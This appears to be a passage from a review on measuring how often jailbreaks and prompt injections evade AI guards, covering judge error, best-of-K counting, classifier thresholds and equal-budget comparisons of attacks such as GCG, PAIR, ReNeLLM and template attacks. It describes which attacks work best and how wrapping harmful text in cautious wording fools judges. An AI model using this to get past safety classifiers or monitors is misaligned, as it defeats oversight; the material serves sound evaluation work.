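Automated attackers have improved since these studies. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections by attacking other models that were learning to resist it. They tested it on scenarios from the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, where people had made about 272,000 attempts. They compared GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 with the contestants on attacks against GPT-5.1. Without feedback from the target, GPT-5.5 succeeded about as often on average as the contestants. It succeeded more often when it could try out its attacks first, and GPT-Red had the highest success rate, well above that of the contestants.

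This result reverses the order Nasr and colleagues found in 2025, but it compares a specially trained attacker with an average over people of very different skill. Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of participants had a disproportionate influence on their results, and the best of them may have performed much closer to GPT-Red. GPT-Red could also receive more information than a contestant, often including the probabilities the target assigned to its words. Wallace and colleagues add that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

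The same study shows why an old contest's prompts are a poor substitute for new human testing. Wallace and colleagues replayed human attacks from the contest against the newer GPT-5.6, and none succeeded. GPT-Red, which could adapt to the model, still succeeded in under 4% of attempts.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts, mostly from 2024, on Crucible, a public site with security challenges for language models. People who used automation on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. The success rate per query was 1.97%.

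But part of the 22-point gap may come from persistence. Users decided for themselves whether to automate, and those who could write a script may have been more skilled or more determined. The labelling adds to the problem. Mulla and colleagues initially labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and most sessions with ten or fewer as manual, so somebody who gave up after five attempts usually counted as a manual failure. They also counted anyone who combined the two approaches on a challenge as automated.

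These studies mostly tested chat models or challenges with mixed defences. *CommandSans* (2025) is more relevant to guards because it tests one classifier, designed to remove planted instructions, on standard benchmarks and then with expert red-teamers. The experts had the source code and full information about the agent, but not the classifier's trained weights, and they could switch the defence off to practise. They found only two distinct strategies that worked, and the developers then retrained the classifier to stop all the successful variants of one. That is a good result against informed people, but the retest used attacks the developers already knew, so it does not show how the retrained classifier would do against experts starting again or against an adaptive search with the same information.

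### Which defence is better?

Both the automated search and the human contestants got past the detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the search succeeded on most samples against every detector, and the contestants produced hundreds of successful attacks. Nasr and colleagues still consider such detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, but a developer should not rely on one to stop a determined attacker who can keep trying.

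MELON and Protect AI look equally weak under automated search, but MELON looks about 20 times as strong against human contestants. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search succeeded on 89% of samples against MELON and 90% against Protect AI. With a thinking version of the same model, 0.4% of human submissions succeeded against MELON and 8.0% against Protect AI.

Different tasks do not easily explain this. Without a defence, human attacks succeeded more often on the task chosen for MELON (11.1%) than on the one for Protect AI (5.1%). The human success rate fell to about 1/28 of its undefended level with MELON, but rose with Protect AI. That increase suggests that the human figures are biased, but the bias would have to be very large to produce the whole difference.

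What the attackers knew may better explain the difference. The 89% probably comes from a search that had been given MELON's design, while the contestants did not know MELON was there. If so, MELON may work well mainly against attackers who do not know about it. Nasr and colleagues could test this by telling new contestants how MELON works and giving them the same task.

The Scale AI study found a similar disagreement. Automated attacks succeeded on 10.0% of 240 requests against LAT and 8.3% against RR, a difference of four requests. People succeeded on 57 more requests against LAT than against RR. A developer who had run only the automated attacks would have had little reason to prefer either defence.

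## How counting rules, judges and thresholds change the rate

A measured evasion rate depends not only on the attacker but also on how many attempts researchers count together, how they judge success, and how much harmless text they allow the classifier to block. Any of these choices can change the rate by tens of percentage points.

### What a rate is an estimate of

An attack success rate is a bit like an opinion poll. A pollster interviews a thousand people to learn about millions, and a researcher who tries 200 harmful prompts wants to know about harmful requests in general. In the framework of Chouldechova and colleagues, three things define the estimand, the quantity that the researcher is trying to estimate:

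- The success criterion is the rule that would separate successes from failures if somebody could apply it perfectly. In practice, a judge stands in for it.
- The goal distribution is the population of harmful requests that matters, including how common each kind is. The test prompts stand in for it.
- The conditions cover everything else, such as the attacker's access and budget, the settings of the system and the number of tries.

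Two teams can use different counting rules, judges or thresholds without noticing, because both call the result an attack success rate. Even results from the same test may not be comparable. If developers trained a new guard on a public set of prompts, a low evasion rate on that set may only reflect memorisation.

Test prompts can also be a poor sample of the requests that matter. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that another group had written to violate AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten concerned political activities, a category for which the other group had reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering one of the ten would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The same problem can make a guard look worse than it is. If a fifth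 of the "harmful" prompts in a test set are harmless, a perfect guard will let that fifth through and receive an evasion rate of 20%.

Researchers can sometimes compare two guards fairly using different attack methods. A developer may want to know how often the best attack within a given budget would get past each guard, and that attack may be a suffix for one and a rewritten request for the other. But each measured rate is then only a lower bound on the best attack's rate, because a better attack than those tried may exist. If researchers measure 50% for one guard and 70% for the other, the first could still be the weaker of the two.

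### One try or many

Chouldechova and colleagues take their main example from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 0.89 for a new attack on Llama 2 13B Chat and 0.31 for GCG. The new attack leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. Huang and colleagues tried 49 settings and drew eight replies with each, for a total of 392 replies per request. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and the judge assessed only that one. For GCG, they drew a single reply, using the suffix from the last of 500 steps.

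The first rate is therefore roughly a best-of-392 rate, and the second is a one-shot rate. If a request has a 1% chance of success per try, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%.

With 392 tries, the new attack could reach a high rate even if each try were less effective than a GCG suffix. A fairer comparison would have given GCG 392 tries too, for example by testing 392 of the suffixes it produced during its search.

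Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment and drew 49 replies per request at each setting. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single reply stayed at about 20% for all but the most random settings, but the chance that at least one of the 49 replies succeeded rose as the settings became more random. Much of the attack's apparent strength therefore came from combining random settings with many tries.

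Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how often an attacker succeeds by simply repeating a request. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks had allowed each jailbreak about 50 tries but gave the unmodified requests only one. When they gave the unmodified requests 50 tries at a very random setting, 83% succeeded on Llama 2 7B Chat. The earlier comparison reported a success rate of 88% for its best jailbreak and below 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so these rates are only roughly comparable. The requests were also the same 160 prompts, many of them hardly harmful, and the model dates from 2023. Even so, a new jailbreak that needs 50 tries should at least succeed more often than the unmodified request does in 50 tries.

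A one-shot rate is not enough to predict what happens after many tries, because requests differ in difficulty. Let *p* be the chance that one try succeeds on a particular request. Then, if tries are independent,

one-shot rate = average of *p*,

best-of-K rate = average of 1 − (1 − *p*)^K.

Three sets of requests can have the same one-shot rate and very different best-of-K rates:

| Chance of success per try | One-shot | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 800 |
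|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 2% for half of the requests, zero for the rest | 1% | 9% | 43% | 50% |
| 100% for one request in 100, zero for the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The random settings made some easy requests less likely to succeed and gave some nearly impossible ones a small chance. The average success rate hardly changed, but many more requests could succeed at least once in 49 tries.

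Which of two attacks has the higher success rate can therefore depend on the number of tries. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. An attack that makes random changes to the text had a lower success rate than ADV-LLM with one try, but a higher rate by 15 tries.

Feng and colleagues also predict the success rate after many tries from a smaller test. They assume that the values of *p* follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Under this assumption, when the number of tries grows from *n* to *N*, the share of requests that have never succeeded is multiplied by about (*n*/*N*)^c. The exponent *c* is small if many requests are almost impossible to break. If 60% of requests succeed within 100 tries, the formula predicts that 84% will succeed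 within 1,000 tries for *c* = 0.4, but only 68% for *c* = 0.1. Using 100 tries per request, their best method predicted the rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

The prediction is less reliable if the beta distribution is a poor fit. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), some requests succeeded on nearly every try, others succeeded rarely, and a large share never succeeded in 100 tries. A beta distribution does not include a separate group of requests with no chance of success, so the researchers had to add one. But 100 failures do not prove that success is impossible. A request with a 0.5% chance per try would fail 100 times in a row 61% of the time, and would succeed at least once in 800 tries 98% of the time.

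Repeating a request can work against a chat model because the model's output is partly random. An input guard normally gives the same text the same score, so resending a blocked prompt achieves nothing. When the guard is tested alone, K therefore has to be the number of different versions of a request, and the best-of-K rate depends on how varied those versions are.

### Other ways to count the same attempts

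A best-of-K rate suits an attacker who needs only one success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) is much stricter and counts a request as broken only if all *k* attempts succeed. If each of five attempts has an independent 50% chance, at least one succeeds 97% of the time and all five succeed 3% of the time. More attempts raise the best-of-K rate and lower the all-*k* rate. The all-*k* rate is more relevant to attackers who need a method to work reliably, perhaps because they cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

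The names of these rules are also inconsistent. Chouldechova and colleagues found that "Top-1" can mean either the share of requests on which at least one of several attacks works or the success rate of the single best attack across all requests. If three attack templates each work on four of 12 requests, with no overlap, the "Top-1" rate is 100% under the first meaning and 33% under the second.

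Researchers can also overstate a template's success rate if they measure it on the same requests they used to pick that template as the best. Suppose they test 100 templates on 50 requests, and every template has a true success rate of 10%. By luck, the best one will typically succeed on about 11 of the 50, or 22%. On new requests, its rate would fall back to about 10%. Comparing this 22% with another team's result for its template on new requests would be unfair even if both teams tested the same guard.

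### Judges that disagree about the same replies

Everything so far assumes a perfect judge. Let *a* be the true success rate. A real judge recognises only some of the true successes, and this share is its true-positive rate, TPR. It also mistakes some failures for successes, and the share of failures it gets wrong is its false-positive rate, FPR. On average, the measured rate is

E(rate) = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*).

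Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with the same true rate, 0.5. The judge is right about 80% of the replies from each system, but it gives one a success rate of 0.46 and the other 0.60. These figures imply the following error rates:

first system: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46,

second system: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60.

The second system looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its replies. This can happen even when the same judge scores both systems with the same overall accuracy.

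The choice of judge can change which model looks more vulnerable to an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 attack on Claude Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a rule-based judge, the attack's success rate was 24% on Haiku and 40% on Sonnet, while with a ChatGPT judge it was 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

False positives distort the results of strong defences most. If a judge has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05, a system with a true evasion rate of 0.5% would get a measured rate of 5.4% on average. A system that never failed would get 5%, so the two would be hard to distinguish.

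Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four automated judges on 596 replies that people had already labelled. One was a classifier trained for this job, and the others were small chat models with instructions to act as judges. Gao reports each judge's precision, the share of its "harmful" verdicts that were right, and its recall, another name for the true-positive rate. These figures imply very different success rates for the same replies:

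| Judge | Precision | Recall | Replies judged harmful | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | – | – | 270 | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 315 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 216 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 50 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 18 | 3% |

All four judges are old models, and Gao did not tune the instructions for the chat models, so better judges could agree more closely. But a researcher who used Qwen2.5-3B without checking it could have reported a strong defence from these replies.

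Gao recommends multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier, this lowers the rate from 53% to 44%, close to the human figure of 45%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it lowers the rate only from 8% to just under 8%, because the correction removes false positives but does not add back the successes the judge missed.

Precision also depends on how common real successes are. The classifier's figure of 0.835 comes from a set in which 45% of the replies were harmful. Suppose that the true rate against a stronger defence is only 2% and the classifier keeps the same TPR of 0.974 and FPR of 0.16. It would then measure about 18%, and multiplying by 0.835 would leave 15%, more than seven times the true rate. In practice, the FPR might be lower, because a strong defence produces many plain refusals that are easy to judge. If researchers know both error rates for the replies in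 their own test, they can rearrange the earlier formula instead:

*a* = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) suggests that error rates from one test may be a poor guide to another. The researchers collected human labels for 6,642 replies that an automated judge had marked as harmful. By their counts, people considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful, although the paper seems to have swapped this percentage with the one for harmless replies. On a smaller sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

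One of the four was the HarmBench classifier, which judged 90% of the replies correctly in Gao's test. In Schwinn and colleagues' test, its accuracy was as low as 45% on Llama-3.1-8B's replies to undisguised requests. Part of the gap is probably due to how they selected the replies. They kept only those that one judge had already labelled harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals that are easy to classify. Their result therefore applies to replies that look harmful at first and doesn't estimate how often judges are wrong across all replies.

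Checking a judge also requires a clear definition of success. Schwinn and colleagues told their labellers to count a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. Anthropic's judges look for specific details instead, but their rules vary between tests. The first bounty required half the checklist score of an unguarded model. In the automated test of the later classifiers, Sharma and colleagues required only a quarter of the topics that such a model would cover, including at least two harmful ones, and added two further checks. The success rates from these tests therefore measure different things, even if every judge applies its rule perfectly.

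Even an input guard's evasion rate can depend on a judge. When an attacker rewrites a request, somebody has to decide whether the new version still asks for something harmful, because if it doesn't, the guard was right to pass it. A lenient judge will count such cases as evasions, and a researcher who doesn't check the rewritten requests will count all of them.

### Attacks that fool the judge

A judge's occasional mistakes add up when an attacker makes many tries. Suppose that a system never gives harmful help, but the judge wrongly marks one reply in 1,000 as a success. With 800 independent tries per request, at least one false success will occur on

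1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

of requests. The best-of-800 rate would be 55% for a system that nobody had broken.

Schwinn and colleagues found this problem in a best-of-N attack that makes up to 10,000 tries per request. In one comparison, the attack had the highest success rate of those they tested, but the lowest once they corrected for the judge's precision. They recommend collecting several apparent successes for each request, because a single one may well be a false positive. A person could also check the apparent successes, which takes little work if there is only one per request.

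The bias is stronger if the attack uses the judge's score as feedback, because the search then favours replies that the judge scores highly, whether or not they are harmful. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that optimised text could substantially inflate scores from language-model judges, and that the judges' robustness depended heavily on the model and the wording of its instructions. Nasr and colleagues included the HarmBench classifier's score in the feedback for two of their reinforcement-learning attacks, which made their manual checks particularly important.

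Judges can also make mistakes that favour the defence. Gao took replies that the judges had correctly marked as harmful and added harmless wording around the harmful text, which was left intact. This changed the verdict on 57% to 100% of replies when the judge was one of three chat models, but on only 3.4% when it was the HarmBench classifier. A small GCG attack using the classifier's weights then changed its verdict on 21 of 30 replies. A chat model that surrounds its answers with cautious phrases could therefore seem safer than it is, even if nobody tries to manipulate the test.

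### What an evasion can cost the attacker

Cunningham and colleagues measured how much capability Claude Opus 4 loses when prompts are disguised with either of two attacks that had exposed weaknesses in Anthropic's older classifiers. The model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, was 74.2% on the normal questions, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other.

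By the formula for the jailbreak tax, the attacks cost the model 34% and 56% of its accuracy. The real loss is larger, because the questions have four options and a model that guessed would get about 25% right. Measured from that level, the first attack left the model with about half of its advantage over guessing:

(49 − 25) / (74.2 − 25) ≈ 49%.

The second left it with only about 15%. A table of evasion rates would count every request that got past the guard as a full success for either attack. But the second attack would be close to useless to somebody who needs correct answers to several hard questions.

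These losses do not directly predict how much capability a model would lose on harmful requests. A multiple-choice question needs one correct answer, while a request for instructions may need a long reply in which a single error matters. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that attackers could probably find other disguises that reduce capability less. The large difference between these two attacks supports that concern, as does the evidence that newer models lose less capability under jailbreaks. Researchers therefore need to measure the loss for each combination of attack and model, and developers should not treat it as a permanent part of the defence.

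### How strict the guard is

Even with a fixed attack and a perfect judge, a guard has a different evasion rate at every threshold. Imagine a guard whose scores for harmless text follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, written N(0,1). Its scores for attacks follow N(3,1), so they are usually higher, but the two groups overlap. If the guard blocks everything above a threshold *t*, then

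false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(*t*),

evasion rate = Φ(*t* − 3),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The last column below shows what happens if an adaptive attacker manages to lower the average attack score from 3 to 1:

| False-alarm rate | Threshold | Evasion rate, attacks at N(3,1) | Evasion rate, attacks at N(1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 0.15 | 0.2% | 20% |
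| 10% | 1.28 | 4% | 61% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 25% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 54% | 98% |

Developers can therefore make almost any guard look robust by letting it block enough harmless text. A better guard may even look worse than a poor one. A second guard that separates attacks from harmless text more clearly, with attack scores at N(4,1), has an evasion rate of 18% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The first guard has an evasion rate of only 4%, but at a false-alarm rate of 10%. At any given false-alarm rate, the second guard would have the lower evasion rate.

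Strict thresholds also offer limited protection when an attacker can keep trying. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the first guard misses 4.3% of the original attacks. If an attacker sends 100 different versions of a request and each independently has a 4.3% chance of being missed, at least one gets through 99% of the time. Real versions of the same request are not independent, so the true figure would usually be lower.

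Companies choose low false-alarm rates because they handle so much harmless traffic. A service that receives ten million harmless requests a day would block a million at a rate of 10%, and 10,000 at 0.1%. For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds for their older system and for the exchange classifier so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The 2025 prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. In the simple model above, moving from the prototype's setting to the 0.1% setting would raise the evasion rate from 0.2% to 54%. The later classifiers were different models with different training, so their actual loss of robustness could be much smaller.

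A false-alarm rate such as 0.1% is incomplete without a description of the harmless text it was measured on. On Anthropic's own traffic, the older system refused 0.073% and the exchange classifier 0.038%, although both had the same target on WildChat. For their deployable classifiers, Sharma and colleagues had allowed false-alarm rates of up to 5% on single-turn WildChat questions, with separate limits for longer conversations and for OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The resulting system refused only slightly more ordinary traffic than the unguarded model, but the increase was more noticeable on questions about chemistry.

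The same problem can affect comparisons that seem carefully matched. Cunningham and colleagues compared separate classifiers with a probe, a classifier that uses little compute because it reads the chat model's internal activity. With each set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the probe caught jailbreaks almost as well as their small separate classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. For a service used mainly by scientists, a fair comparison would require raising the probe's threshold, and the probe would then miss more attacks.

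Measuring low false-alarm rates also requires large samples. Sharma and colleagues measured the rise of 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from ordinary traffic, so it corresponds to only 19 extra refusals. If each refusal is independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. A sample of that size could hardly distinguish a false-alarm rate of 0.05% from one of 0.1%, since it would contain about three false alarms in the first case and five in the second.

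For AI agents, researchers often report completed tasks instead of false alarms. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Protect AI detector reduced task completion from 74% to 39% in the experiments by Nasr and colleagues, so the agent lost nearly half of the tasks it could otherwise complete. This does not mean that the detector blocked half of all harmless documents. If a typical task required ten documents and a single false alarm was enough to ruin it, a false-alarm rate of about 6% per document would produce the same loss:

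0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.54,

and 54% of 74% is about 40%. With five documents per task, the rate would have to be about 12%.

The search attack succeeded about as often against Protect AI as against PromptGuard, and PromptGuard left task completion almost unchanged. To learn which detector better separates attacks from harmless text, researchers would need to adjust the thresholds until both agents completed the same share of tasks. They would then need to rerun the search rather than reuse the old attacks, because the original search used each detector's verdicts at its original threshold.

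## Studies that repeat attacks under equal budgets

In 2026 several groups reran well-known attacks under equal budgets to test the published rankings, many of which did not hold. The groups attacked chat models, mostly without a separate guard, so the success rates do not measure evasion of any particular classifier. But the results show how much of the difference between two attacks can come from the budget, which is also a problem when comparing guards.

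### A shared limit on calls to the target

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 attacks, each limited to 100 calls to the target model per request. A request counted as broken, and the attack stopped, once the judge, Llama Guard 4, classified a reply as harmful. Refusals and practice calls counted towards the limit. The targets were two Llama 3.1 models and GPT-4o, all from 2024, and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models from 2025.

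Seven of the attacks used the same small language model to write their prompts. Three were fixed sets of templates, and the last, Best-of-N, makes random changes to the text. The table shows success rates for five of the attacks on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, averaged over the five targets:

| Calls allowed | ReNeLLM | TAP | Best-of-N | Rainbow Teaming | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
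| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 24.4% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 92.4% | 45.2% | 38.4% | 33.4% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 55.0% | 43.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 77.2% | 54.4% |

ReNeLLM leads at every budget, but the order of the other attacks changes with the number of calls allowed. Among the eight attacks without fixed templates, PAIR ranks last with one call, third with five and sixth with 100. It is ahead of Best-of-N at five calls but 24 points behind it at 100.

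A static attack also did better than most of the adaptive ones. CodeAttack, a set of eight fixed templates, succeeded on 91% of the requests with at most eight calls. Apart from ReNeLLM, none of the attacks that used a language model reached that rate with 100 calls.

The ranking of the attacks changed again on newer models. With 20 calls and GPT-4o as the judge, ReNeLLM succeeded on 31% of requests to GPT-5, 54% to Gemini 3.1 Pro and 21% to Claude Sonnet 4.6. TAP succeeded on 50%, 12% and 43%, respectively, and Best-of-N on no more than 12% for any model. He et al. then used what they had learned to build a new attack, which succeeded on 85%, 80% and 46%. Testing GPT-5 or Gemini with only the older attacks would have made them seem much more robust than they were.

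The tests on Claude are among the few in these studies that involve a content filter. The service marked some calls as blocked by the filter, and the researchers compared three versions of their attack. One version succeeded on more requests than another (46% against 38%), even though the filter blocked more of its calls (40% against 29%).

Attacks that make the same number of target calls can differ in how much they use the attacker's own model. ReNeLLM broke 60% of requests on the smaller Llama model with a limit of one target call, while PAIR needed a limit of 13. But ReNeLLM called its attacker model an average of 17.5 times per request, compared with 7.1 for PAIR. An attacker worried about being noticed would prefer ReNeLLM, and one short of computing power might prefer PAIR.

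The confidence intervals in the study come from resampling the requests, so they do not show how much the results would vary between runs. That variation may be large. Against the larger gpt-oss model, Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 47% of the JailbreakBench requests but none of 200 HarmBench requests. With a different attacker model, it succeeded on 22% of the HarmBench requests, so the zero may reflect a failed run.

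### How much comes from extra tries and how much from the judge

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), like the study by Chouldechova and colleagues, measured how often an attacker succeeds by simply repeating a request. The researchers sent 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2-7B, a model from 2023, and drew 100 replies to each at an ordinary randomness setting. They used three judges to score the replies. The first counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third, Qwen3-30B, scores how specific and convincing a reply is.

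They also ran eight attacks on the same model and requests, with between one and 25 replies per request:

| Judge | Unmodified request, one reply | Best of the eight attacks | Unmodified request, 100 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Classifier | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0% | 30% | 50% |

Under every judge, asking 100 times without any attack worked better than the best attack. The attacks had far fewer replies, so this result does not show that they are useless.

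One of the researchers also read the replies and estimated that about 42% of the requests had received at least one harmful answer. By that estimate, the extra tries accounted for about 42 points of the 100% in the first row. The other 58 came from the judge, which accepted incoherent text as long as it contained no refusal. The estimate is informal, but it is close to Qwen3-30B's result.

The choice of judge mattered even more for an attack that translates requests into less common languages. Across three models, this attack had the highest success rate of the eight when the judge looked for refusal phrases (96.0%) and the lowest when Qwen3-30B was the judge (2.7%). On Vicuna-7B, 31 of the 50 replies examined had only translated the request back into English.

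Nguyen and colleagues also tested two attacks on Vicuna under equal budgets, with Qwen3-30B as the judge. Under the original budgets, DeepInception, a fixed template, succeeded on 32% of requests with one reply per request, while an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% with up to 25 replies. When both could use up to five replies, DeepInception's success rate rose to 66% and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%.

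With a single reply, 24% of unmodified requests had succeeded, so the rewriting attack with five replies did worse than no attack. The gap is only four requests out of 50 and could be chance. The change also reduced separate searches from five to one, so the limit on replies may not explain the whole drop. The researchers did not repeat any of these runs.

### The best setting, the average setting and any setting

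Most attacks have settings, such as the number of rounds or the instructions for the attacker model, and papers often report only the best combination. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two additional measures. The Variant Sensitivity Measure shows how far the best setting lies from the average:

sensitivity = (best success rate − mean success rate) / best success rate.

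It is 0 if all settings work equally well and approaches 1 if only one works. Union Coverage is the share of requests that at least one setting breaks. They tested two attacks on 100 HarmBench requests:

| Attack and target | Settings | Best | Mean | Sensitivity | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
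| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

Maple and colleagues conclude that different settings break different requests, so a developer who looks only at the best one will underestimate the threat. But Union Coverage also gives the attacker more tries. At its maximum number of rounds, PAIR succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests on Mistral-7B with three different sets of instructions. If these had been three independent tries with the same chances on every request, at least one would have succeeded on

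1 − 0.47 × 0.45 × 0.31 ≈ 93%,

which is more than the 88% observed. The result therefore doesn't show that each set of instructions has its own specialty. The study lacks the equal-budget control that could show this, which would be to run the best setting three times.

Sensitivity has a different weakness, because it depends on which settings the researchers include. Six of the 36 settings for bijection learning effectively turned off the attack's disguise by leaving every letter unchanged. On Mistral-7B, these six settings succeeded on 49% to 81% of requests, while no setting with the disguise exceeded 28%. If only those six were included, the sensitivity would fall from 0.80 to 0.19. The attack's best setting was one of the six, which suggests that these small models could not follow the disguise.

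The researchers accept that the result at the best setting fairly measures the strongest single attack. An attacker who knows which setting to use doesn't care about the average. Union Coverage is more useful for measuring an attacker who can try everything, provided the report counts every try.

### One count of operations

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, convert the work of the target, the attacker model and the judge into a single number of arithmetic operations. They use a standard approximation for language models:

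operations ≈ 2 × number of parameters × number of tokens.

Computing a gradient requires a backward pass through the model, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Each attack's total is the number of operations per request it uses before it has broken half of the requests. The table gives these totals for HarmBench, in trillions of operations. The template attack disguises requests by choosing from eight ready-made templates.

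| Target | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters, after preference training | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| The same, with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

GCG needed 20 times as many operations against the larger Qwen2.5 model as against the smaller one, but the template attack needed only 2.8 times as many. The larger model therefore gave little protection against the template attack, which needed the fewest operations. With the extra safety training on Qwen3, PAIR and the templates needed somewhat more operations, but GCG became more effective. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) compared four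 types of attack and also found that attacks which rewrite prompts usually achieve more per operation than attacks which optimise tokens.

GCG ran for only ten steps in these tests, with 128 candidates per step. This gave it 1,280 candidates per request, or 0.5% of the usual 256,000. "Not reached" therefore means that GCG had broken fewer than half of the requests by that point. Every attack got ten steps, which is a reasonable budget for PAIR but a very small one for GCG.

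The judge model also accounts for much of the operation count. Based on the paper's token lengths, an 8-billion-parameter judge processes about 2,000 tokens for every 250 or so that the target generates. In the template attack on a target of the same size, the judge would account for nearly nine tenths of the operations, although a real attacker could read the replies instead of using a judge model. The totals also seem too low, because a single verdict on 1,800 tokens should take about 29 trillion operations, which is more than the table lists for some entire attacks.

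*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the ranking of models by robustness changed with how an attack divided its compute between optimising the prompt and drawing replies. One optimisation step can take up to 100 times as much compute as drawing another reply, and attacks that drew 100 to 200 replies could reach the same level of harm with far fewer steps.

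### What each unit leaves out

Counting target calls leaves out everything the attacker does in private. A suffix that took 256,000 evaluations on an open model counts as one call when the attacker sends it to a company's service. He et al. acknowledge that the count omits the human work of writing CodeAttack's templates, the length of the prompts and the price of each call. They still prefer target calls because every black-box attack needs them, outsiders can count them, and companies limit them and may suspend accounts that send suspicious requests.

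*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Menon and Cheng, 2026) reduces the credit for each success by up to 20%, depending on how many extra calls the attack made to the target, because each call is another chance of detection. This lowered GCG's success rates by 7.0 to 8.7 percentage points, although the reasoning applies only to calls that a company can see, and it would not normally see GCG's steps. PAIR lost exactly a fifth of its success rate, the maximum, on all three models. Its reported drops of 3.4 to 12 points therefore reflect only how often it succeeded, not how many calls it needed.

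Counting operations includes the private computing but leaves out human thought. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), an early study that used this unit, points out that a list of ready-made jailbreaks would count as zero operations. Compiling the list may have taken somebody weeks. Researchers can't calculate the operations accurately for a closed model, because the company does not publish the number of parameters.

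A budget in working hours includes the time attackers spend thinking, but it treats every attacker's hour as equal. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) shows how much skill can matter, although it counts candidate attacks instead of hours. Of 1,000 random combinations of known techniques, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 500 combinations that experts assembled from the same techniques, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 for Gemini. The experts' success rate per candidate was about 12 times as high on Grok and 26 times as high on Gemini.

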